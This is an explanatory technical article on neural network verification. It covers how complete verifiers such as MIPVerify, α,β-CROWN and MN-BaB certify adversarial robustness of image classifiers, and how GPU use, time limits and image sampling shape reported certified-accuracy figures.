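# GPU time and time limits in certifying test sets with complete neural network verifiers

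## What does it mean to certify a test set, and why is there a time limit?

Researchers in neural network verification, a field of computer science, try to prove mathematical statements about what a trained network does. The most studied case is image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are images that the network misclassifies after changes so slight that a person would hardly notice them. An attack program can search for such images, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. A verifier looks for a proof that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. Certifying a test set means running a verifier on each image in the set and counting the proofs.

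The number of certified images depends on how long the verifier may run on each one. An image may take anywhere from a fraction of a second to days, so researchers set a time limit per image and count any image still undecided at the limit as not certified. Two groups can therefore report different numbers for the same network if they use different time limits.

### The property for a single image

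Much of the work uses two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. TinyImageNet is harder, with images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The usual network is CNN-7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained and certified a version with more than ten million parameters.

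The network receives a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, which give the red, green and blue of each pixel. Suppose the test image x₀ shows a frog and the perturbation radius ε is 2/255. The allowed inputs are all x in which no number differs from its counterpart in x₀ by more than 2/255. Image files store these numbers as integers from 0 to 255, so each may move up or down by at most two steps. Mathematicians call the largest change in any coordinate the l-infinity distance, and the set of allowed inputs an l-infinity ball, although its shape is a cube in 3,072 dimensions. Even if we count only images with integer values, each number has up to five choices, which gives up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, versions of the frog, far too many to test one by one.

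The network gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Write f(x)[i] for the score of class i and y for the correct class. The margin at x is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

m(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( f(x)[y] − f(x)[i] )

The local robustness property is the claim that this margin stays above zero everywhere in the ball:

min over all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε of m(x) > 0

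Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the problem reduces to finding the sign of this minimum. The verifier therefore never needs its exact value. Any guaranteed lower bound above zero proves that the network classifies every allowed image as a frog, and one allowed image with a negative margin disproves it.

### From a quick attack to a complete search

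The first step, before any compute-heavy method, is to run the network on x₀ itself. If the network classifies the frog as a truck, the image cannot count as certified and needs no further work.

The next step is an attack, commonly projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts somewhere in the ball, takes small steps in the direction that lowers the margin, and moves back inside whenever a step leaves the ball. If it finds an image that the network misclassifies, that image is a counterexample and the property is false. If the attack finds none, the property is still undecided.

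The third step is to calculate a bound that takes little compute. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. Mao and colleagues give a toy case, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. ReLU, the standard nonlinear function in these networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The sum lies in [−2, 2] and its ReLU in [0, 2], so y lies in [0, 2], which proves that y is never negative.

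A small change to the toy example shows how the method fails. Let y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. This equals 1.5 − |x|, so y is never below 0.5. IBP bounds each ReLU within [0, 1], subtracts the worst case of both, and gets a lower bound of −0.5. The two worst cases cannot happen together, because x cannot be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals do not capture this. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that a negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be loose.

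Splitting the toy example into cases fixes this. For x ≥ 0 the second ReLU is zero, and for x ≤ 0 the first is zero. The bound becomes 0.5 in both cases, which is enough to prove the property. Modern complete verifiers do this on a large scale with branch and bound, which keeps splitting an undecided problem and bounding the pieces. Mao and colleagues try IBP first, then a tighter bound called CROWN-IBP, and run the complete verifier MN-BaB only on images that neither could certify.

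Only unstable neurons need splitting. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between l and u over the whole ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs its input unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases it is linear. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier must approximate it or treat its two cases separately. If every ReLU were stable, each of the nine score differences for the frog would be a linear function a·x + c on the ball, with the exact minimum a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |a₃₀₇₂|), and verification would require no search.

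Certified training makes a network easier to prove robust, usually by including propagated bounds in the loss, and produces networks with few unstable neurons. For a CNN-7 trained at ε = 2/255 with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack-based loss with an IBP loss, Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons between 1.53% (from sampling) and 3.42% (from IBP). In a large network, that still leaves many neurons to split.

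*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MN-BaB, calls a method sound if every property it proves holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. IBP is sound but incomplete, as the second toy example shows. A complete verifier would decide every property correctly given unlimited time and memory, but in practice both are limited, so it may leave some properties undecided.

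Soundness is a property of the mathematics, but the programs that implement it have bugs and use rounded arithmetic. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), the report on this year's round of an annual competition between verifiers, lists one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 3,164 solved instances. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Refutations are easy to check, because the organisers can feed the counterexample to the network and look at the output. Proofs are much harder to check, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

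When run on one image, the verifier proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or leaves it undecided, usually because time ran out but sometimes because the program ran out of memory or crashed. In VNN-COMP, an instance consists of a network, a property, and a time limit.

### Why no verifier is always fast

With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Good bounds let a verifier discard most of them, but there are strong reasons to think no method can avoid exponential growth every time.

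*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard argument. It showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that meets one set of linear constraints while its output meets another is NP-complete. For the frog, the question is whether some allowed image gives another class a higher score. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

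Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses. With n clauses, its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies them all, so anyone who could always answer the network question quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. Since real inputs can take values between 0 and 1, the construction needs a further device to keep them close to the two ends.

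Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof, including in that last device, and repaired them, so the result stands. In their repair, the certificate lists which of its two cases applies to each ReLU. Once the list is fixed, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve efficiently, so the hard part is choosing the cases. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, the whole problem takes only polynomial time.

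Robustness means that no bad input exists, so verifying it is the opposite problem. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, showed that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and l-infinity balls. A false property therefore always has a short refutation, which an attack may find in seconds, but a true property may not have a short proof, unless NP and co-NP are the same class.

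Verification can be hard even when a network is shallow or its weights are not finely tuned. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), it is already coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added random noise to every weight and proved that no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

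All of this concerns the worst case, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard to verify. The theory would still hold if every CIFAR-10 image took a second to verify, so the evidence that some take longer is empirical. Mao and colleagues also trained a CNN-7 with PGD, using attacked images but no propagated bounds in the loss. At ε = 2/255 it classified 72.41% of the test images correctly and withstood a strong attack on them. They then gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten, so they reported the certified accuracy as approximately zero. Many of those images may well be robust, but nobody has proved that they are.

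Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) write in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* that nobody knows what makes some instances harder than others, so one cannot tell beforehand whether a given run will finish within its time budget. Without a limit, a single hard image could hold up the other 9,999 indefinitely. The 1,000-second cutoff is a practical choice, based on how much money and time people are willing to spend rather than on the mathematics.

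### Certified accuracy and the attack upper bound

Certified accuracy, which some papers call verified accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved the local robustness property within the time limit. The attack upper bound is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails. The goal is to know the true robust accuracy, the share of images for which the property holds whether or not anyone has proved it. It is at least the certified accuracy if the verifier is sound, and at most the attack upper bound because any image that the attack breaks is not robust.

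Mao and colleagues report that the CNN-7 trained with MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255 classifies 78.82% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The attack puts an upper bound of 67.69% on robust accuracy, and the certified accuracy is 64.41%. The difference of 3.28 percentage points is 328 of the 10,000 images, which the attack could not break and the verifier could not certify. Each of these images is either robust or not. A longer run might prove some robust and raise the certified accuracy, or find counterexamples for others and lower the upper bound.

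Newer tools still leave some images undecided. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposer of one VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on six networks produced by certified training, with 10,000 images per network and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, and the rate ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the networks.

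## What takes the time inside a complete verifier?

A complete verifier spends most of its time repeatedly computing bounds for subproblems that differ by only a few splits. It takes a subproblem from a list, splits it, and computes a lower bound on the margin for each part. It discards every part whose bound is above zero and puts the others back on the list. The search ends when the list is empty or a counterexample is found. Verifiers differ in how they compute bounds and choose splits, but the loop is much the same. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed that several earlier complete methods, including Reluplex, are special cases of this loop.

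A rough cost model follows from this loop:

running time ≈ N × c / p

Here N is the number of subproblems, c is the time to bound one of them alone, and p is the effective number that the hardware handles at once. The model leaves out start-up time, such as the time spent on the attack. A full search tree over k unstable ReLUs has 2ᵏ leaves, one for each possible case, and nearly twice as many subproblems in all.

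In an experiment described below, a GPU verifier needed about 0.00044 seconds per subproblem on a small CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, a full tree over 20 unstable ReLUs takes about 15 minutes, one over 30 takes 11 days, and one over 40 takes 31 years. Real networks often have hundreds of unstable ReLUs per image, so a verifier finishes only if its bounds close almost every branch early.

### MILP: a yes-or-no variable for every unstable ReLU

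The oldest of the three designs passes the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, which writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver then searches for an allowed image on which a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

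Stable ReLUs need only a linear equation. For an unstable ReLU with input x, output y and bounds l < 0 < u on x, the program gets a variable a that is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0  
y ≥ x  
y ≤ u·a  
y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third constraint forces y down to 0. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, which together with the second gives y = x. These are the two cases of the ReLU, so the encoding is exact.

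The solver begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the last two constraints gives

y ≤ u·(x − l) / (u − l)

which is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x it encloses a triangle, and the relaxed y may lie anywhere inside. If a wrong class can still win under these looser rules, the solver picks one of the variables, fixes it to 0 in one copy of the program and to 1 in another, and solves both. A MILP solver therefore runs its own branch and bound, with a linear program for every subproblem. Each additional unstable ReLU is one more variable that it may have to fix, and in the worst case it doubles the tree.

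Loose bounds make the triangles larger. Suppose the true range of x is from −0.1 to 2. At x = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxed output can reach 0.095 even when the verifier uses this exact range. If the verifier's bounds are −2 and 2, the relaxed output at the same point can reach 1. The error then spreads to later layers, where it widens the bounds and makes more neurons appear unstable.

Tjeng and colleagues tested a replacement of this kind on a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the proper bounds l and u, the solver averaged fewer than two subproblems and 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the averages rose to 1,279 subproblems and 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images timed out.

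In the normal runs, MIPVerify took 3.52 seconds per image, of which 3.44 went into computing the bounds l and u and 0.08 into the search that solves the mixed-integer program. It computes the bounds with interval arithmetic first and solves linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. Using linear programs from the start raised the time for the bounds to 7.66 seconds.

The number of unstable ReLUs predicts running time much better than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The one from certified training had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds. The other, trained on attacked images, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network ten times as large, also from certified training, had 312 unstable ReLUs and took 46 seconds. But the number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully determine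 the running time. A network with only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. Its bounds had ruled out none of the nine rival classes before the search began, while those of the fastest network had ruled out between six and seven.

MILP is still a strong choice for small networks. Ferrari and colleagues ran ERAN, a tool that combines tight bounds with a partial MILP encoding, on a small convolutional MNIST network. It certified 73.2% of the first 1,000 test images, which equals the upper bound set by attacks. The GPU-based branch-and-bound tools certified between 69.8% and 71.6%. On ResNet8-A, a larger CIFAR-10 network that they trained on attacked images, ERAN certified 11% and the branch-and-bound tool MN-BaB certified 23%.

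### α,β-CROWN: linear bounds on a GPU

Linear programs are hard to solve in parallel on a GPU. α,β-CROWN instead propagates linear bounds through the network, which takes little more than matrix multiplications.

Linear bounds solve the earlier toy problem, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, without a split. IBP gave a lower bound of only −0.5. The upper edge of the triangle gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Substituting both cancels x and gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the exact minimum.

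In a deep network the verifier works backward from the output:

1. It writes the lead of the correct class over one rival as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each unstable ReLU in that layer by a line. Where the coefficient is negative it uses the upper edge of the triangle, and where it is positive it uses a line below the ReLU.
3. It multiplies by the layer's weights, which turns the expression into a linear function of the layer before.
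4. It repeats the last two steps until only the pixels remain, and then calculates the minimum over the ball directly.

The lines for each unstable neuron depend on its bounds l and u. The verifier computes these bounds by the same procedure, treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output, so bounding the margin requires first bounding many neurons in earlier layers.

**The slopes α.** Any line y = αx with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, but some slopes give much tighter bounds than others. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1 has a minimum of 0.1 on the interval from −1 to 1, at x = 0. With α = 0, replacing ReLU(x) with αx leaves −x/2 + 0.1, so the lower bound is −0.4. With α = 1, the bound is also −0.4. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which proves that f is positive on the interval.

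α,β-CROWN looks for good slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks. Every α in the range gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any point without risking a false proof. In an early version of the method, Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the first bound and up to 10 for each later subproblem. Every step costs another pass through the network, so the number of steps multiplies c directly. In return, better slopes also tighten l and u in the middle layers. A linear program has to take those as given, and for this reason the optimised bounds can end up tighter than the solver's.

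**The multipliers β.** After a split, one subproblem replaces the ReLU with zero and the other replaces it with its input. This removes the error at that neuron, but plain bound propagation ignores the split's condition on the sign of that input. Xu and colleagues prove with a tiny network that this can make the search incomplete. Two ReLU neurons both receive x, between −1 and 1, and the margin is the first ReLU minus the second plus 0.1, so it is always 0.1. In the subproblem where the first neuron is off and the second is on, the margin becomes −x + 0.1, which has a minimum of −0.9 over the interval. The proof fails because this bound is negative and no neuron is left to split.

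The bound so far doesn't use the fact that the first neuron is off only when x ≤ 0. When x ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0, βx is never positive, so adding it cannot raise the function, and the minimum of −x + 0.1 + βx is a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the bound is 0.1, which is positive, so the subproblem is closed.

Xu and colleagues called a linear programming solver in such cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead attached a multiplier β to every split and optimised the multipliers together with the slopes α by gradient ascent. They proved that, for fixed l and u, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions. If the splits contradict each other, the bound can rise without limit, so the verifier can drop the subproblem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes bound propagation with branch and bound as the state of the art, and β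 as the way to enforce the splits. Ladner and colleagues list cutting planes among the later additions.

**Which neuron to split.** Trying every possible split would take too long, so verifiers estimate which one will help most. BaBSR, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, uses a quick formula to predict how much each split would raise the bound, then picks the highest-scoring neuron. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates, computes bounds for them, and picks the one with the best result. Wang and colleagues compared the two on 100 properties of Base, a CIFAR-10 network with 3,172 ReLUs, with a one-hour limit for each property. FSB reduced the average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 seconds to 118.

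**Batching.** The subproblems on the list don't depend on each other, so a GPU can bound many of them in one pass. Xu and colleagues picked up to 400 at a time for the Base network, split each in two, and bounded all the results together. Batching cut the average time from 94 seconds to 12 on properties that an older verifier had found easy, and from 1,384 to 634 on hard ones, much less than a 400-fold gain. Timeouts limited the gain on hard properties, because 13% of them ran to the one-hour limit, which alone added about 470 seconds to the average. Small trees may also never have 400 open subproblems at once.

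Batching did not make up for poor bounds. When Xu and colleagues kept the batches but left the slopes unoptimised, the easy properties took 587 seconds because the GPU had to work through a much larger search tree. The older verifier, which solved linear programs one after another, took 522 seconds.

### When does a tighter bound pay for itself?

Wang and colleagues' results for the Base network let us estimate c / p for several tools by dividing the average time by the average number of subproblems. The active-set method in the table also runs on a GPU, and it uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle relaxation.

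| Verifier | Average time | Average subproblems | Time per subproblem | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 2.3 s | 36% |
| Active set, BaBSR | 382 s | 12,005 | 0.032 s | 7% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 0.00044 s | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 0.00057 s | 3% |

The counts include properties that timed out, so they measure how many subproblems each tool processed rather than how many a full proof needs. This matters most in the first row, where the tree looks small largely because the solver can finish only about 1,500 linear programs in an hour.

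The second and third rows are the more informative comparison because their branching rule and share of timeouts are nearly the same. On this network, the active-set method explored 42 times fewer subproblems, but each one took 72 times as long, so it was slower overall than the method with the faster-to-compute bound.

It can easily go the other way. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two neurons

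z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  
z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the margin is 2.5 − z₁ − z₂. Each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangle relaxations give z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Then z₁ + z₂ is at most x₁ + 2, which can reach 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. Because this bound is negative, the verifier has to split on the first neuron. The half with that neuron off is verified without another split. The half with it on still has a bound of −0.5, so the verifier splits it on the second neuron and verifies both parts. Including the original problem, the verifier solves five subproblems.

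The sum z₁ + z₂ never actually exceeds 2, because the two inputs cannot both be large. A verifier that uses this joint constraint gets a margin of at least 0.5 immediately. If its bound takes three times as much computation, the total is 3 units, compared with 5 for the method with the looser bound.

That saving is modest, but it grows quickly with the size of the network. Let the margin be 0.5 plus the sum of five terms of the form 2 − z₁ − z₂, each with its own pair of inputs. The triangle bound is off by 1 for every pair, so the method that uses only triangles must settle all five pairs before it can close a branch. Each pair takes three leaves, which makes 3⁵ = 243 leaves and 485 subproblems. The method with joint constraints still needs only one subproblem, which takes 3 units. More generally, a tighter bound that lets the search stop two levels higher in a full binary tree removes about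 three quarters of the subproblems, which more than makes up for each one taking three times as long.

### MN-BaB: fewer subproblems at a higher price

MN-BaB makes this trade. Its multi-neuron constraints are linear inequalities over the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in one layer, such as z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. A relaxation that treats every neuron separately cannot express such a constraint, however well the verifier chooses its lines. MN-BaB takes the constraints from an earlier incomplete verifier, PRIMA, and enforces each with a multiplier γ ≥ 0, just as β enforces splits. In the example with one pair, it would add γ·(z₁ + z₂ − 2) to the margin. The added term is never positive, and with γ = 1 everything cancels except the constant 0.5. Gradient ascent adjusts α, β and γ together.

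The multipliers also help to choose the next split. A large γ after optimisation means that the bound depends heavily on that constraint and is sensitive to the neurons in it. Active constraint score branching (ACS) therefore scores each neuron by the sum, in absolute value, of the γ-weighted coefficients on its input and output. The verifier splits the neuron with the highest score, which makes that neuron exact. It already has the multipliers, so the scores require no further pass through the network.

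Cost-adjusted branching (CAB) takes into account that splits differ in price. A split in layer k leaves l and u unchanged in all layers up to and including k, but the verifier has to recompute them in every later layer. Ferrari and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

cost of a split in layer k = sum over later layers i of 2 · dᵢ · Cᵢ

where dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i, Cᵢ is the cost of one backward pass from there to the input, and the 2 stands for the lower and the upper bound. CAB divides the score of each candidate by this cost. A neuron near the input must then promise a larger improvement than one near the output.

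Ferrari and colleagues switched these parts on and off for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and 10,340 ReLUs each. ResNet6-B was trained with stronger regularisation, which makes a network easier to verify. They set ε = 1/255 and a limit of 600 seconds per image, and used the first 100 test images, so each percentage point is one image.

| Branching | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A: certified | Average time | ResNet6-B: certified | Average time |
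|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 30% | 0.4 s | 58% | 0.7 s |
| none | yes | 39% | 13.2 s | 61% | 4.1 s |
| BaBSR | no | 42% | 247.1 s | 61% | 78.3 s |
| BaBSR + CAB | no | 46% | 219.3 s | 63% | 64.9 s |
| FSB | yes | 45% | 239.7 s | 64% | 67.0 s |
| BaBSR | yes | 47% | 212.8 s | 63% | 65.5 s |
| BaBSR + CAB | yes | 48% | 202.7 s | 65% | 51.1 s |
| ACS | yes | 51% | 186.4 s | 65% | 52.0 s |
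| ACS + CAB | yes | 55% | 170.7 s | 67% | 37.8 s |
| *Attack upper bound* | | *75%* | | *71%* | |

On ResNet6-A, a single bound without search certifies 30 images in 0.4 seconds each. Branching with the standard rule, BaBSR, raises this to 42 images at 247.1 seconds each. Multi-neuron constraints without branching certify 39 images in 13.2 seconds each, which is most of the same gain in about a twentieth of the time. The full method certifies 55 images, 13 more than BaBSR alone, and is also faster, averaging 170.7 seconds. It leaves 20 images undecided, neither certified nor broken by the attack.

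In the first two rows, the constraints make the initial bound 33 times as slow to compute on ResNet6-A, far more than the factor of three in the toy example. They are still worth using because they shrink the search tree. Ferrari and colleagues report that the constraints cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude, and that ACS cuts it by one to two more on most properties.

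The average times fall much less than that, mainly because of timeouts. With BaBSR alone, 33 images withstood the attack but were not certified. If each ran for the full 600 seconds, they account for 198 of the 247.1 seconds in the average over 100 images. For the full method, the 20 such images would account for 120 of 170.7 seconds. So well over half of the computing time probably went to images the verifier left undecided.

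A difference of three or four images out of 100 in the table is weak evidence for ranking one branching rule above another, and on the easier ResNet6-B the first and last rows differ by only nine images. The gain also disappears on networks where bounds that take little compute already work well. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the full version of MN-BaB certified 45.8% of 1,000 images and β-CROWN certified 46.3%.

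### GPU, CPU and memory

The three designs use hardware differently. A MILP solver runs entirely on the CPU, and Tjeng and colleagues used eight CPUs and no GPU. It gains little from a GPU, but it can verify different images on different processors.

In α,β-CROWN, the GPU runs the heaviest computations, which are the backward passes, the gradient steps and the bounds for each batch. Wang and colleagues paired one GPU with a single CPU. Xu and colleagues also ran their version without a GPU and found that eight CPU cores were far slower than one core plus a GPU, especially on wider and deeper networks. Even one core alone was much faster than BaBSR with linear programs, so part of the progress comes from the algorithm rather than the hardware. The CPU is still useful where exact methods are practical. For some small MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time limit tightening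 l and u with mixed-integer programs before branching.

MN-BaB also solves for its bounds on the GPU, but Ferrari and colleagues ran it with 16 CPU cores and one RTX 2080 Ti. Its constraints come from PRIMA, which used 20 CPUs and one GPU in Wang and colleagues' comparison. This suggests that PRIMA builds the constraints largely on the CPU.

GPU memory limits how many subproblems fit into a batch, which in turn limits p. The network's weights take up little of that memory, but each subproblem needs its own slopes for every unstable neuron and every bound the verifier optimises. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured peak memory for an MNIST network with 1.5 MB of weights. It was 212 MB with a batch of 512 subproblems and 1,537 MB with 4,096, or about 0.37 MB per additional subproblem. Dividing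 the weights between two GPUs therefore saved no memory during branch and bound, and the slopes would have to be divided instead.

Small networks leave room for very large batches. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying control systems, describes processing tens of thousands of subproblems at once. Batches are much smaller for image classifiers with tight bounds. On ResNet6-A, MN-BaB handled 100 subproblems at a time after a split in the last layer, but only 4 after a split in the first, because an early split leaves more bounds to recompute and store. An early split therefore adds arithmetic and reduces parallelism, but CAB's formula counts only the arithmetic. On ConvSuper, an MNIST network with 88,500 ReLUs, the batches shrank to between one and eight subproblems, and Ferrari and colleagues found no settings that let β-CROWN fit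 into memory.

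## How does a time limit turn into a certified accuracy figure?

Take N test images and a time limit of T seconds for each. At the end of the run every image is in one of four groups: the network misclassified it from the start, a counterexample refuted its robustness property, the verifier proved the property, or the image is still undecided. Write P(T) for the number of proved images and U(T) for the number of undecided ones. The certified accuracy is then

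C(T) = P(T) / N

If the verifier is sound, only the undecided images could go either way, so the true robust accuracy R on these N images satisfies

C(T) ≤ R ≤ C(T) + U(T) / N

Suppose a researcher runs a verifier on 1,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The network misclassifies 200, an attack breaks 100, the verifier proves 600 robust, and 100 remain undecided. Certified accuracy is 60%, and the true robust accuracy on these images is between 60% and 70%. If doubling the limit to 2,000 seconds yields two more proofs and one more counterexample, certified accuracy rises to 60.2%, the upper bound falls to 69.9%, and 97 images remain undecided.

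A longer limit never widens the interval if the verifier just continues the same search. A single run at 1,000 seconds then also gives the certified accuracy for every shorter limit, because one can count the proofs that finished within 100 or 300 seconds. This doesn't work if the search itself depends on the limit. Wang and colleagues' runs on small MNIST networks, for example, spent up to 80% of the limit on tightening bounds before branching, so a different limit would have changed the search.

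If counterexamples come only from the attack, the upper end of the interval equals the attack upper bound. Branch and bound can lower it by finding more counterexamples. In MN-BaB, each linear bound on the margin reaches its minimum at a corner of the ball, where every pixel value has moved by the full ε up or down. The verifier runs the network on that corner, and if the network misclassifies it, the property is false. For networks from certified training, Mao and colleagues combined a PGD attack with this search, so their two accuracy columns give the interval. It is 3.28 percentage points wide for the MTL-IBP network described earlier. For a network trained with IBP, at the same radius and time limit, it runs from 55.99% to 56.10%, so extra compute could add at most 0.11 points to the certified accuracy.

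Sometimes the certified accuracy equals the upper bound. Ferrari and colleagues report that on ConvBig, an MNIST network with 34,688 ReLUs, ERAN certified 78.6% of the first 1,000 images, which was also the upper bound. This figure is therefore the true robust accuracy on those images, and a longer time limit would not change it.

### Solved and certified

A verifier solves an instance when it proves or refutes the property. Only proofs count toward certified accuracy. In the invented example with the 1,000-second limit, the attack and the verifier together solve 700 of the 800 correctly classified images, or 87.5%, but certified accuracy is 60%. If an attack broke every image, every image would count as solved and certified accuracy would be zero.

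The difference is large in real data too. Ferrari and colleagues' ResNet8-A classified 83 of the first 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Counterexamples refuted 13 of these, MN-BaB certified 23, and 47 stayed undecided. This means 36 of the 83 images, or 43%, were solved, and the true robust accuracy on the 100 images could be from 23% to 70%.

VNN-COMP gives credit for both proofs and counterexamples, so its counts of solved instances are not certified accuracies. Similarly, about 95% of the 60,000 benchmark runs that Ladner and colleagues describe ended before the limit, but one cannot tell from the timeouts alone how many ended in a proof.

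### Which images count?

Researchers often run a verifier on only part of a test set to save time. With 100 images, each image accounts for one percentage point of certified accuracy. For a random sample of n images with a certified share p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 60%, this is 4.9 points for 100 images, 1.5 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. This sampling uncertainty is separate from the interval above, which covers only the images in the run. It matters less when comparing two verifiers on the same 100 images, because the easy and hard images are the same for both.

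The first images in a dataset may also not be a random sample. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained "student" networks to imitate the internal features of "teacher" networks trained on attacked images. De Palma certified the same students on the full evaluation sets and on the first 500 images:

| Dataset and radius | Full set | First 500 images |
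|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.60% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.52% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.88% | 32.6% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 13.96% | 5.6% |

The two figures agree well on CIFAR-10. On downscaled ImageNet, which has 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, the figure for the first 500 images is less than half the figure for the full set. The standard error for a random sample of that size would be about 1.5 points, so chance doesn't explain a gap of more than eight points. Perhaps the files are sorted by class, in which case the first 500 would cover only ten classes. On TinyImageNet, the certified accuracy on the first 500 images is higher than the 32.30% of the full set that withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images.

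Mao and colleagues estimated that certified accuracy was approximately zero for their PGD-trained networks, using only ten images per network. If a verifier could certify a quarter of all images, a random ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. De Palma's results support the estimate for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where a similar network trained on attacks alone reached 1.2% on 500 images. But they cast doubt on it for TinyImageNet, where De Palma's teacher, which has nearly the same standard accuracy as Mao and colleagues' network, reached 17.4% on the first 500 images with a limit of only 600 seconds. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the networks and verifiers differ and those 500 images seem easier than average, but ten images are too few to rule out a figure like 17%.

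### What does the clock measure?

A 600-second limit can allow very different amounts of work per image. If the verifier treats the nine rival classes of a CIFAR-10 image as separate problems with 600 seconds each, one image may take up to 90 minutes, and a single undecided rival leaves the whole image undecided. A TinyImageNet image has 199 rival classes, so the same rule would allow about 33 hours.

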